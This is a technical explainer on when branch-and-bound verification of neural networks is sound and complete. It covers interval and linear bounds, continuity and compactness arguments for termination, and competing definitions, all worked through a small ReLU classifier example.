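# When refinement-based verification of neural networks is sound and complete: continuity, compactness and convergence

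## What does a verifier decide, and when is its answer sound or complete?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs. Testing runs the network on one input at a time, and it cannot cover every input close to a given one because those inputs form a continuum. Networks sometimes fail on the inputs that testing misses. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) shows the well-known picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a tiny change to the image. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a requirement, and tries either to prove that the network meets the requirement on every input in the set or to find an input on which it does not.

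Many verifiers work by refinement, usually called branch and bound. They compute a range guaranteed to contain the network's outputs. If the range is too wide to show whether the network meets the requirement, they split the problem and repeat the computation on each piece. Whether the answers are correct and whether the procedure stops depend on the network, the input set, the quality of the bounds and how close the worst input comes to breaking the requirement.

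### From labels to margins

A classifier assigns each input to one of m classes. It computes a function f that takes a list of n real numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns a real-valued score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score.

The requirement that researchers study most is robustness, which means that small changes to an input should not change its label. To define this precisely, fix an input x₀ whose correct class is c, choose a size ε, and let the perturbation set X contain every x whose distance from x₀ is at most ε. If distance means the largest change in any single coordinate, X is a box. The reachable output set, f(X), contains every output that the network f produces on inputs from X. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines verification as deciding whether f(X)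 lies inside a set of acceptable outputs. Computing f(X) exactly usually takes a lot of computation, so many verifiers compute a larger and simpler set that contains it. If every output in the larger set is acceptable, so is every output in f(X). If some are unacceptable, the verifier cannot tell from this set whether the requirement fails, because f may never produce those outputs on inputs from X.

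An example from Anderson and colleagues is small enough to follow by hand. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and two classes, numbered 0 and 1. The hidden neurons apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Write a and b for the outputs of the two neurons and s₀ and s₁ for the scores:

- a = ReLU(x − 1) and b = ReLU(2x + 1)
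- s₀ = 2a + b + 1
- s₁ = −a + b + 2

At x = 0 the scores are 2 and 3, so the label is 1. (The paper prints the first score as 1, but its weights give 2.) At x = 2 the scores are 8 and 6, so the label is 0.

The label jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 4/3 and gives no warning on the way. At x = 1.33 it is still 1, exactly as it was at x = 0. A verifier therefore works with the margin, the score of the right class minus the best score among the others:

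g(x) = f_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of f_j(x).

In the example the correct class is 1, the term b cancels, and the margin is g(x) = 1 − 3·ReLU(x − 1). The margin is 1 up to x = 1, then falls with slope −3, reaching 0.01 at x = 1.33 and crossing zero at x = 4/3. Every operation used to compute g from x (multiplying by weights, adding, ReLU, taking a maximum) is continuous, so a small change in x produces a small change in g. The proof that refinement terminates uses this continuity.

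Robustness on X means that g is at least zero everywhere on X. Equivalently, the worst-case margin m, the infimum of g over X, is at least zero. On [−1, 1] the example has m = 1. On [−1, 2] it has m = −2, and every x above 4/3 is a counterexample. On [−1, 4/3] it has m = 0.

Other requirements can be written the same way. A property function h takes the network's output, and the input too if the requirement mentions it, and returns a number that is at least zero exactly when the requirement is met. The margin function is then g(x) = h(f(x)). Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders, with the requirement that the score for "do nothing" stays below 1,500 when a slow intruder is at least 55,947 feet away. Here h is 1,500 minus that score, which matches the requirement except when the score is exactly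 1,500. For compound requirements, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, encode "both conditions" as the smaller of two margins and "either condition" as the larger. They attach the result to the network as extra layers, so the verifier only has to find the sign of one minimum.

Conventions differ on whether a tie between scores counts as robust. In the example, both scores equal 16/3 at x = 4/3. Anderson and colleagues require the right class to score strictly higher, so under their definition the network is not robust on [−1, 4/3]. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) accepts ties, so under its definition the network is robust there. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) assigns a tied input to the class with the lowest number, here class 0, so x = 4/3 is misclassified and the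 network is not robust. Albarghouthi assumes that ties do not occur. The condition g ≥ 0 accepts ties, and the choice of convention can change the verdict only when m is exactly zero.

### The refinement loop

A verifier needs bounds on g over a whole box at once, and the simplest source of them is interval arithmetic. It replaces each number in the computation by an interval that contains it, following a few rules:

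- To add two intervals, add the lower ends and add the upper ends.
- To multiply by a constant, multiply both ends, and swap them if the constant is negative.
- To subtract [l′, u′] from [l, u], take [l − u′, u − l′].
- To apply a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, apply it to both ends.

The result always contains the true range, but it can be much wider because interval arithmetic does not track how quantities depend on each other. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that adds x and −x. Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and returns [−1, 1].

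If the lower bound on g is at least zero, the requirement holds on the box. If the upper bound is negative, every point of the box violates it. When the bounds straddle zero, the verifier splits the box. In outline, following the version that Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, give for ordinary verification:

```
refine(g, X):
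    undecided ← {X}
    while undecided is not empty:
        select a box B and remove it from undecided
        compute L and U with L ≤ g(x) ≤ U for all x in B
        if L ≥ 0:        discard B
        else if U < 0:   return "violated" and a point of B
        else:            split B into smaller boxes that cover B
                         and add them to undecided
    return "holds"
```

The outline doesn't specify which box to select, how to compute the bounds or where to split. Suppose the verifier takes the oldest box first, bounds the two scores separately by interval arithmetic, subtracts the resulting intervals, and splits at the midpoint. On X = [−1, 1] the first neuron is always inactive, so a = 0, and the run goes as follows.

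| Box | Range of b | Range of s₀ | Range of s₁ | Bounds on g | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 3] | [1, 4] | [2, 5] | [−2, 4] | split |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [1, 2] | [2, 3] | [0, 2] | discard |
| [0, 1] | [1, 3] | [2, 4] | [3, 5] | [−1, 3] | split |
| [0, 0.5] | [1, 2] | [2, 3] | [3, 4] | [0, 2] | discard |
| [0.5, 1] | [2, 3] | [3, 4] | [4, 5] | [0, 2] | discard |

The three discarded boxes cover [−1, 1], so the loop returns "holds". The true margin is 1 at every point, but the first lower bound was −2 because the subtraction paired the smallest possible s₁, which needs b = 0, with the largest possible s₀, which needs b = 3, and no single input gives both. On these boxes the lower bound is 1 minus the width of the range of b, so splitting helps by narrowing that range. With the strict inequality of Anderson and colleagues, a lower bound of 0 would not be enough to discard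 a box, and the same loop would end with seven boxes instead of three.

A verifier can also complete this proof without splitting. Because the subtraction s₁ − s₀ directly follows the last layer, the verifier can merge the two into a single formula, 1 − 3a + 0·b, before it substitutes intervals. The bounds on [−1, 1] are then exactly [1, 1], and the proof takes one step. How much refinement a problem needs therefore depends on how the verifier computes its bounds as well as on the function g.

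On X = [−1, 2] the loop should find a violation. With the separate score bounds, it splits repeatedly toward the right end of the interval. The bounds are [−7, 6] on [−1, 2], [−5, 4] on [0.5, 2], and [−3.5, 1.75] on [1.25, 2]. The upper bound turns negative only on [1.625, 2], where it is −0.125. This is slow because the loop waits for a box on which every point is bad, when one bad point is enough. Evaluating g at the midpoint of [1.25, 2] would have given −0.875 one split earlier. The algorithm of Anderson and colleagues therefore begins each round with a gradient-based search for an input with a low margin, and computes bounds only if that search fails.

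### What "sound" and "complete" mean

Liu and colleagues, Boetius and colleagues, and Szász and colleagues agree that if a sound verifier reports "holds", the requirement holds. They disagree about what else soundness requires, and they disagree much more about completeness.

Liu and colleagues apply soundness only to the answer "holds". Their formal definition calls a solver complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. They list termination, finishing after finitely many steps, as a separate property. The introduction to their survey uses a weaker definition of completeness, under which an algorithm is complete if it returns "holds" whenever the property holds. Szász and colleagues adopt this weaker definition, which requires nothing of the algorithm when the property fails. Boetius and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it produces only valid proofs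 and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time.

Four simple programs show how much these definitions differ. Two of them use an attack, a heuristic search for counterexamples that stops after a fixed number of attempts and reports only points whose margin is negative. The last column follows the definitions we use from here on. A verifier is sound if every definite answer it gives, "holds" or "violated", is correct, and complete if it reaches a definite answer in finite time on every problem in a stated class.

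| Program | Liu and colleagues, formal definition | Boetius and colleagues | Szász and colleagues | From here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that returns "holds" if it finds nothing | complete only | neither | complete only | complete only |
| Attack that returns "unknown" if it finds nothing | sound only | sound only | sound only | sound only |
| One round of interval bounds that returns "violated" if L < 0 | sound only | neither | sound only | complete only |
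| Prover that confirms every true requirement and returns "unknown" on every false one | sound only | sound only | both | sound only |

Szász and colleagues themselves point out the oddity in the first row. Their definition of completeness requires only that a verifier return "holds" when no counterexample exists, and the attack does so because it finds none. The definitions also disagree about the second row. Bunel and colleagues call an algorithm unsound if it can only prove some false properties false, and Anderson and colleagues call attacks "unsound" because they offer no certainty that a network is robust. Under the other definitions the same attack is sound because it never returns "holds", but it can't prove that a property holds.

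Completeness, as used here, is useful only together with soundness, since a program that prints "holds" for every problem is complete. Completeness also depends on the stated class, because a verifier may reach an answer on every problem for one kind of network and run forever on some problems for another.

Soundness and completeness also require the verifier's question to have one fixed meaning, which the field has only partly achieved. Tools commonly read the network from an ONNX file and the requirement from a file written in the VNN-LIB language. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of VNN-LIB lacked a precise syntax, semantics and type system, and that the meaning of ONNX models is informal and keeps changing. The new version states abstractly what any network format must supply for a query to have a definite meaning.

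The field's annual contest penalises wrong answers but not missing ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that a tool earns 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", earns nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. The organisers generally do not know the true answers in advance, so when tools disagree, a tool that claims a violation must supply an input that the organisers can run through the network. Every problem also has a time limit, and the limits for a set of related problems may total at most six hours. The contest therefore measures how often a tool answers in time, not whether it is complete.

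The refinement loop is sound if its bounds are valid and the pieces of each split cover the box they replace. Each point of X then always lies either in a discarded box, where g is at least zero, or in a box still on the list. When the list is empty, every point lies in a discarded box, so "holds" is correct. "Violated" is correct because the loop returns it only when an upper bound proves g negative. This argument holds for any g, even a discontinuous one.

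*Fast and Complete* (2020) points out that earlier work had usually taken the completeness of branch and bound for granted, and that completeness can fail even if the procedure considers every subdomain with sound bounds. Boetius and colleagues describe a procedure as complete if it takes the oldest box first, bounds it with interval arithmetic and splits it by bisection. This combination settled [−1, 1] after five boxes, but with separate score bounds it never finishes on [−1, 4/3], where the worst-case margin is exactly zero.

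## Why do continuity and compactness make a finite proof possible?

On [−1, 1] the loop proved a property of infinitely many inputs by examining five boxes. On [−1, 4/3] the same loop runs forever. A theorem guarantees that the loop stops in cases like [−1, 1], but its proof fails in cases like [−1, 4/3]. The theorem assumes that the perturbation set X is nonempty and compact, and that the network f and the property function h are continuous. Then some input in X attains the worst-case margin m. If m is not zero, refinement reaches the correct answer after finitely many steps, provided that the bounds tighten as boxes shrink and the loop does not postpone any undecided box forever.

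### A worst input exists

A function g is continuous at a point x if, for every tolerance η > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that g(y) differs from g(x) by less than η for every point y in X that is less than δ away from x. For the same η, δ may differ from point to point.

In n-dimensional real space, a set is compact exactly when it is bounded and closed. A bounded set fits inside some finite box, and a closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. The usual perturbation sets are compact because they are boxes that include their faces or balls that include their surfaces. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, give a practical reason for working with closed sets. If measurements of the input are imprecise, nobody can tell a set X apart from its closure, which is X together with all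 its limits. Adding the limits also doesn't change whether g is at least zero throughout the set, because if g is continuous on the closure and at least zero on X, it is at least zero at the limits too.

The proofs below use two properties, each equivalent to compactness for sets of this kind:

- **Sequence property:** every sequence of points in X has a subsequence that converges to a point of X.
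- **Cover property:** whenever a family of open sets covers X, finitely many of them already cover X. A set is open if it contains a small ball around each of its points.

The first step is to show that the reachable output set f(X) is compact. Given any family of open sets that covers f(X), each open set has a preimage, the set of inputs in X that f sends into it. Because f is continuous, each preimage is open within X, and together the preimages cover X. Because X is compact, finitely many of them cover X, so the matching open sets cover f(X). Pauly (2012), in *On the topological aspects of the theory of represented spaces*, proves a more general version in the same way, by turning the question about outputs into one about inputs.

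The same argument applied to h shows that g(X), the set of all margins, is a compact set of real numbers. It is bounded, so it has an infimum m, which belongs to g(X) because the set is closed. Some input x* in X therefore has g(x*) = m. This is the extreme value theorem. If the requirement involves the input as well as the output, the argument works with the function that sends x to (x, f(x)), which is continuous whenever f is.

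The second step is uniform continuity, which means that for each tolerance η a single δ works at every point of X. Suppose that for some η no single δ worked. Then for every k = 1, 2, 3, … there would be two points x_k and y_k of X, less than 1/k apart, whose margins differ by at least η. By the sequence property, a subsequence of the x_k converges to a point x of X. The matching y_k converge to the same x, because the distance between x_k and y_k shrinks to zero. Since g is continuous at x, g(x_k) and g(y_k) both converge to g(x) along this subsequence, which contradicts their differing by at least η.

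In the running example, g(x) = 1 − 3·ReLU(x − 1) never changes faster than 3 units per unit of x, so δ = η/3 works everywhere. A function with such a limit K on its rate of change is Lipschitz with constant K. Anderson et al. and Boetius et al. both assume that their networks are Lipschitz, which is a stronger condition than continuity. The square root, for example, is continuous on [0, 1] but not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit near 0. On a compact set, continuity is enough for the theorem, though it doesn't give a formula for δ.

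### Positive, negative and zero margins

The gap on a box is U − L, the difference between the verifier's two bounds. If the bounds are valid, the gap is at least the variation of g on the box, so it can be small only if g varies little there. Uniform continuity ensures that g varies little on every box below a certain size. We also assume that for any positive target, there is a box size below which every gap is smaller than the target.

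**If m > 0**, the verifier can discard any box small enough for the gap to be less than m. Every margin on such a box is at least m, so U ≥ m and L > U − m ≥ 0. Since X is bounded, finitely many boxes of that size cover it, and repeated halving brings every remaining box below that size after finitely many rounds. The loop then has nothing left to split and returns "holds". The verifier does not need m or the required size in advance, because it keeps splitting until it can discard every box.

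A simple bound gives a sufficient box size. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) evaluates g at the centre c of a box. If the box has a diagonal of length d, every point in it is within d/2 of c, so g is at least g(c) − K·d/2 on the whole box. Since g(c) is at least m, this lower bound is nonnegative whenever d ≤ 2m/K.

In the running example with X = [−1, 1.3], the smallest margin is m = 0.1, at x = 1.3, and K = 3. The bound therefore certifies every interval no longer than 0.2/3, or about 0.067, so dividing X into 35 equal pieces would be enough for a proof. Bisection needs only four. The whole interval gets a lower bound of −2.45 and each half gets −0.725, so the loop splits all three. Three of the resulting quarters get 0.1375 and the last gets 0.1, so the loop discards all four. Bisection needs fewer pieces because the 0.067 limit depends on the smallest margin in X, while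 most of the interval has a margin of 1 and can be certified in much larger pieces.

**If m < 0**, let x* be an input with g(x*) = m. By continuity, g stays below m/2 throughout some small box around x*, or the part of that box inside X. On [−1, 2], for example, x* = 2 and m = −2, and g is below −1 at every point of X above 5/3. Without continuity, g could be negative at only one point, and then no box with more than one point would have a negative upper bound.

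Refinement reaches the patch without being directed there. Any box that contains x* has L ≤ m < 0, so the loop never discards it. If every undecided box is eventually processed, the loop keeps splitting the boxes around x* until it either finds a violation elsewhere or reaches a box containing x* with a gap smaller than |m|. On that box U < L + |m| ≤ m + |m| = 0, and the loop returns "violated". A verifier that also evaluates g at centres can stop sooner, because the centre of a box containing x* has a margin of at most m + K·d/2, which is negative once d < 2|m|/K. On [−1, 2], this condition holds for any box that contains 2 and is shorter than 4/3, which is why the midpoint of [1.25, 2] is a counterexample.

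**If m = 0**, neither argument works, because both require a gap smaller than zero. On any box containing x*, L ≤ 0 ≤ U. The loop can never return "violated", and it can discard the box only if L is exactly 0. On [−1, 4/3], the centre bound with K = 3 happens to give exactly 0 on the last quarter, so the loop stops. K = 3.1 is an equally valid limit on the slope, but with it the loop never stops.

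If X is compact but not a box, such as a ball, the same reasoning applies to the part of each box that lies in X, using any point in that part instead of the centre.

### A finite cover is a finite proof

The case m > 0 has another proof, which starts from individual inputs. If g is positive at every point of X, then by continuity each point x has an open ball around it on which g stays above g(x)/2. One evaluation at x, together with a bound on how fast g changes, certifies every input in such a ball. The balls cover X because every point is the centre of one. There are infinitely many balls, too many to check, but by the cover property finitely many of them still cover X.

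For [−1, 1.3] the finite list is short. With a slope limit of 3, g stays positive at every point closer to x than g(x)/3. Four inputs suffice:

| Input | Margin | Inputs it certifies (ends rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 1 | −1.03 to −0.37 |
| −0.1 | 1 | −0.43 to 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 to 1.33 |

Anyone can check this proof without repeating the search that found it, by computing four margins, confirming the slope limit, and confirming that the intervals overlap and reach past both ends of X. The boxes that a refinement loop discards form a proof of the same kind. Compactness guarantees that a finite cover exists, and refinement is one way to find it.

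The finite list also gives a positive lower bound on m. If the balls around x₁, …, x_N cover X, then g is greater than the smallest of g(x₁)/2, …, g(x_N)/2 everywhere on X. This minimum is positive because it is taken over finitely many positive numbers. An infinite list may have no positive lower bound, as happens on [−1, 4/3), where the radii of the certified balls approach zero near the missing endpoint.

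### The job of each premise

A continuous function g that is positive at every point of a compact set X is therefore bounded away from zero on X. This holds for any verification method because it depends only on X and g.

Because f is continuous, the scores at one input constrain the scores at nearby inputs. If scores could jump anywhere, knowing them at a million inputs would not limit the scores at the next one. The property function h, which expresses the requirement in terms of the scores, is also continuous, so a small enough change in the scores changes its value only slightly. This would not hold for a property function that returned only 1 for a right label and −1 for a wrong one, because it jumps at ties, as the label does.

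The proof uses only the continuity of g. Assuming that f and h are each continuous is the usual way to guarantee this, since composing continuous functions gives a continuous function.

Anderson and colleagues prove termination without using an attained minimum. They assume that the input region has finite diameter and that a Lipschitz-type condition applies to both the network and the verifier's output sets. This condition supplies one δ for the whole region, so compactness is no longer needed for uniform continuity. Their algorithm also stops whenever it finds a point whose margin is at most a small positive number, so the point it returns may narrowly meet the requirement.

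The theorem covers compound requirements because the minimum and maximum of continuous functions are continuous. If two margins a and b each change by less than η, then min(a, b) and max(a, b) also change by less than η. Encoding "and" as a minimum and "or" as a maximum therefore keeps the overall margin continuous, as does any finite combination of the two.

Boetius and colleagues use such a combination to study fairness in hiring. One of their conditions is min(s_yes − s_no, −x_a) ≥ 0, where x_a is 1 for a person in the historically advantaged group and 0 otherwise. It holds exactly when the network answers yes (counting a tie as yes) about a person outside that group. They also allow division and monotone functions in their property functions, but the continuity of these must be checked separately. Division is continuous only where the denominator is nonzero, and a monotone function can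 be discontinuous, as a step function is.

Negating a margin changes how ties count, because the negation of g ≥ 0 is g < 0, while −g ≥ 0 also holds when g = 0. An infinite "and", which takes the infimum of the margins, can destroy continuity. For example, the functions max(1 − kx, 0) for k = 1, 2, 3, … are each continuous on [0, 1], but their infimum is 1 at x = 0 and 0 everywhere else.

### "For all" as a computation that finishes

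Computable analysis, the study of computation on continuous data, gives the same result without using boxes or bounds. A program receives a real number x as an endless stream of rational approximations, the kth within 2^−k of x, and must produce any output after reading only finitely many. Every computable function is therefore continuous, because a program that has read only part of the stream cannot distinguish x from numbers close to it. As a result, a program that gave one of two labels to every real number would have to give them all the same label. Crook, Morgan and colleagues apply this theory to classifiers in *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, and avoid the problem by letting a classifier run forever on some inputs, such as those where two scores tie.

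A condition is confirmable if some program halts when the condition is true and runs forever when it is false. For a computable g, the condition g(x) > 0 is confirmable because a program can compute g(x) to within 2^−k for k = 1, 2, 3, … and halt as soon as the approximation exceeds 2^−k. This test doesn't work for g(x) ≥ 0, because when g(x) is zero, every approximation is also consistent with a slightly negative value. The inputs that satisfy a confirmable condition form an open set.

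Joining two confirmable conditions with "and" or "or" gives another confirmable condition. An infinite list of confirmable conditions joined with "or" is also confirmable, since a program can test all of them in parallel and wait for one to succeed. Pauly points out that an infinite list joined with "and" may not be confirmable. A program that halts has looked at only finitely many of the conditions, so it cannot have confirmed the rest. The statement "every x in X satisfies g(x) > 0" joins uncountably many conditions with "and", one for each input, but it is confirmable if X is compact and the program has enough information about X to recognise when open sets cover it.

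*Synthetic Topology*, an introductory essay, credits the computer scientist Martín Escardó with observing that this property characterises compact sets. In *Synthetic topology of data types and classical spaces* (2004), Escardó aimed to explain classical topology conceptually and to extend its theorems to new settings with the same short proofs. Pauly follows this approach and calls a space computably compact if some program, given any open set, halts exactly when that set is the whole space.

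His proof that this definition yields finite subcovers relies on a halting program having read only part of its input. Suppose a program receives an endless list of open sets U₀, U₁, U₂, … and halts exactly when they cover X. When it halts, it has read nothing about the sets beyond some U_N. The sets U₀ to U_N must already cover X. Otherwise, we could replace every later set with the empty set, and the program would still halt even though the new list does not cover X.

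A verifier can run two searches in parallel. One goes through all finite collections of boxes with rational corners, computing bounds with increasing precision, and halts when it finds a collection that covers X and on which the bounds prove g > 0. The other goes through the points of X with rational coordinates and halts when it confirms g < 0 at one of them. If X is a box with sides of positive length and g < 0 anywhere in X, then by continuity g < 0 at one of these rational points. The cover search halts when m > 0, the point search halts when m < 0, and neither halts when m = 0.

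Crook and colleagues prove a result of this form for any computable classifier, whatever its architecture. One of their functions takes a closed ball around an input x and returns 1 if every point of the ball gets the same label, and 0 if a point strictly inside the ball gets a different label from x. If some points get no label and no second label appears, it returns no answer. In the running example, the ball of radius 1 around x = 1/3 ends exactly at the tie x = 4/3, so the function returns no answer there. Their result establishes that the question is answerable in principle, but they state that their procedures are not meant for implementation, and they make no claims about running time.

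If one program can confirm every open condition that holds throughout X, then X is compact. A better algorithm therefore cannot remove the need for compactness in general. A verifier can work on non-compact sets only by using a special property of the functions it accepts.

Compactness also ensures that a network with m > 0 keeps a positive margin throughout X after any sufficiently small change to its weights. *Intersections of compactly many* (2020) proves that if each point x of a compact set X has an open set V_x that varies continuously with x, then the intersection of all the V_x is open. Let V_x be the set of weights that give the network a positive margin at x. The intersection is then the set of weights that give a positive margin on all of X, so that set is open. For example, 1 − 3·ReLU(x − 1) keeps a positive margin on [−1, 1.3] if the coefficient 3 increases to any value below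 10/3, and the margin at x = 1.3 reaches zero when the coefficient is 10/3.

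## Which bounds and splitting rules make refinement converge?

When m is not zero, continuity and compactness ensure that X has either a finite proof or a whole patch of violations. Whether the loop finds the proof or a violation depends on how it bounds a box, where it splits the box and which box it takes next. Boetius and colleagues give a condition for each choice. Their verifier computes probabilities, such as the probability that a network recommends hiring a randomly drawn applicant, so two of the conditions must be changed to apply to a claim about every input.

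### Convergent bounds, shrinking boxes and fair selection

Bounds are convergent if the gap U − L goes to zero as the box shrinks to a point, and equals zero when the box is a single point. The second condition matters for inputs such as age in whole years, where finitely many cuts leave boxes that contain only one point. On such a box L and U both equal g(x), so the loop can always decide it.

Boetius and colleagues call a splitting rule dimension-alternating if it eventually shortens boxes in every dimension where they have positive length. More precisely, for any box and any such dimension, repeatedly splitting the box and all its pieces must eventually produce at least one piece that is shorter than the original box in that dimension.

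The dimension-alternating condition is too weak for ordinary verification, which must prove a claim about every input. Suppose that on the unit square a rule halves the x₁ side of every box that touches the left edge, and halves the longest side of every other box. The rule is dimension-alternating because each box on the left edge soon produces a piece away from the edge, which the rule then cuts in x₂. But the box that still touches the edge always keeps its full height, and if the bounds on this strip are loose because of that height, refinement never ends. A verifier that computes probabilities can ignore the strip, since its probability goes to zero as it gets thinner.

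The convergence proof of Boetius and colleagues uses the stronger property that every undecided box shrinks to a point. Ordinary verification also needs this property, meaning that the length of the longest side must go to zero in any infinite sequence of boxes where each is cut from the one before. Researchers in global optimisation, the study of finding a function's smallest value over a region, call a splitting rule with this property exhaustive.

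Boetius and colleagues require the selection rule to eventually pick every box on the list that has positive probability. Verification must also cover boxes of probability zero, because a violation may lie in a region where the chosen distribution puts no probability. A selection rule is fair if it eventually picks every undecided box.

Anderson and colleagues prove that their tool, Charon, terminates under two assumptions. Let D(I) be the diameter of a region I, the largest distance between two of its points. The first assumption is that there is a fixed λ < 1 such that cutting every region I produces two pieces with diameter less than λ·D(I). The second is that there is a constant K_N for the network N such that the output set the verifier computes for I has diameter less than K_N·D(I). A piece produced by k successive cuts of I then has diameter below λᵏ·D(I), and its computed output set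 has diameter below K_N·λᵏ·D(I), which goes to zero as k grows.

Both assumptions are stronger than convergence. For example, interval bounds on the square root converge, but no constant K_N works for them near 0. The assumptions also give a depth at which the computed output sets are as small as required. Anderson and colleagues need no condition on selection because Charon also stops at points whose margin is positive but tiny. This limits every sequence of cuts to a fixed depth, so the number of boxes is finite and their order doesn't matter.

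### Why interval arithmetic converges

Each layer of a network widens intervals by at most a fixed factor. The interval for a weighted sum has a width equal to the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, and ReLU never widens an interval. If every input interval has width at most w, the output intervals therefore have width at most L·w, where the constant L depends only on the weights.

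In the running example, with x in an interval of width w, the interval for a has width at most w and the interval for b at most 2w. The score s₀ = 2a + b + 1 therefore has width at most 4w, and s₁ = −a + b + 2 has width at most 3w. Subtracting the two intervals gives a gap of at most 7w. The gap reached this bound on [1.25, 2], where it was 7 × 0.75 = 5.25. The margin changes by at most 3w. The overestimate shrinks in proportion to w, so it can't prevent convergence.

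The general theory comes from Ramon Moore's work on interval analysis, and Boetius and colleagues restate two of its theorems. Let F be a method that computes bounds on f over a box. Suppose that F is exact on single points and that its bounds for a box always contain its bounds for any smaller box inside it. The fundamental theorem of interval analysis then states that the bounds are valid. This holds because, for any x in a box B, the bounds for the single point x equal f(x) and lie inside the bounds for B.

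The other theorem shows how quickly subdivision reduces the overestimate. Suppose we cut each side of a box of width w into M equal parts, bound every piece, and take the union of the results. If F widens intervals by a factor of at most L, the width of the union exceeds the width of the true range by at most 2Lw/M. For the running example on [−1, 1], with L = 7 and M = 4, this bound is 7. The actual excess is 2, because the four pieces give [1, 1] once and [0, 2] three times, while the true margin is 1 throughout.

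If a property function involves division and the interval for a denominator contains zero, the interval rule for 1/z returns an infinite bound. If the true denominator is bounded away from zero on X, its interval excludes zero once the boxes are small enough, and the gap then shrinks as usual.

### Linear bounds

Interval arithmetic forgets that a and b both come from the same x. Linear bound propagation keeps part of this information by bounding each neuron with straight lines, and CROWN is a well-known method of this kind. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need an approximation. If the input z of a ReLU ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, CROWN uses

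αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line has slope α, which is 0 if |l| ≥ |u| and 1 otherwise. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. A ReLU whose input doesn't change sign is linear, so it needs no approximation. CROWN works backward from the output to the input. To get a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU with a positive coefficient by its lower line and each one with a negative coefficient by its upper line. The result is a linear function of x, whose minimum over a box lies at a corner. The upper bound works the same way with the lines exchanged.

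On [0.5, 2], the running example has margin 1 − 3·ReLU(z), where z = x − 1 lies between −0.5 and 1. The two lines bounding ReLU(z) are z and (2z + 1)/3, so the margin lies between 2 − 2x and 4 − 3x. This gives bounds of −2 and 2.5, compared with −5 and 4 from separate interval bounds on the scores. The true range is −2 to 1.

The error of each line is at most a fixed fraction of u − l, the width of the neuron's input range. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the difference is −lu/(u − l), which is at most (u − l)/4. The lower line is off by at most the smaller of |l| and |u|, which is at most (u − l)/2. As the box shrinks, each neuron's input range shrinks, so both errors go to zero.

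Extending this to a proof for a whole network takes some work because CROWN can give a worse bound on a smaller box. For a single ReLU on [−3, 2], the lower line and the lower bound are both 0. On [−1, 2], CROWN switches to the lower line z, and the lower bound drops to −1. Moore's theorems assume that this never happens. Boetius and colleagues therefore introduce a cruder method, used only in the proof. For a ReLU with input range [l, u], it returns [0, 0] if u ≤ 0 and [l, u] otherwise. This rule satisfies Moore's assumptions and never widens an interval, so its bounds converge. They then show, layer by layer, that CROWN's bounds always lie inside these cruder bounds, so CROWN's gap goes to zero at least in proportion to the width of the box.

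Their proof covers fully connected ReLU networks, and they expect similar arguments to work for other architectures. The proof also allows any slope α between 0 and 1, so verifiers that tune the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the bounds still converge.

### Relaxations that don't follow the box

The proof for CROWN assumes that the range [l, u] that determines a neuron's lines is at least as tight as the range that the cruder method computes on the current box. Interval arithmetic on the current box satisfies this, as does running CROWN on each earlier layer in turn, but the ranges computed on the original box generally do not.

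Reusing the original ranges saves time, and it is sound, because lines that are valid on a large box are also valid on every piece of it. It can still prevent the loop from ever finishing. Consider

g(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x) on X = [−1, 1].

The margin is 0.25 for negative x and 0.25 + x for positive x, so m = 0.25. Over [−1, 1], the upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2, which equals 0.5 at x = 0. Every permitted lower line for ReLU(2x) equals 0 there, so the lower bound at x = 0 is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. If the verifier keeps these lines, every box that contains 0 has a lower bound of −0.25 or less, however small. Its upper bound is at least 0.25, so the loop always splits it again.

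A verifier that recomputes the lines finishes after one cut at x = 0. On [−1, 0] both neurons are inactive and the lower bound is 0.25. On [0, 1] both are active, the margin is exactly 0.25 + x, and the lower bound is 0.25. Tuning the slopes of the old lines would not have helped, because all the lower lines pass through the same point at x = 0. Neuron splitting would help, because it treats the active and inactive cases of a neuron separately.

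### Lipschitz bounds and ReachLipBnB

A Lipschitz constant K that is valid on the original box X is also valid on every piece of X, so it can be reused after each split. The bound still tightens because it multiplies K by the size of the current box. Entesari and colleagues use this in their verifier, ReachLipBnB, which computes K once, before the search starts, with a convex optimisation method called LipSDP. Each later box needs one evaluation of the network and a little arithmetic. The method also applies to activation functions other than ReLU, as long as their slopes stay between two fixed limits.

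ReachLipBnB looks for the smallest value of a linear function of the network's outputs, to within a chosen accuracy ε. The margin between two classes is such a function. On a box with centre c and diagonal d, it pairs the lower bound g(c) − K·d/2 with g(c) itself, which is an upper bound on the smallest value of g there. These differ by at most ε whenever

d ≤ 2ε/K.

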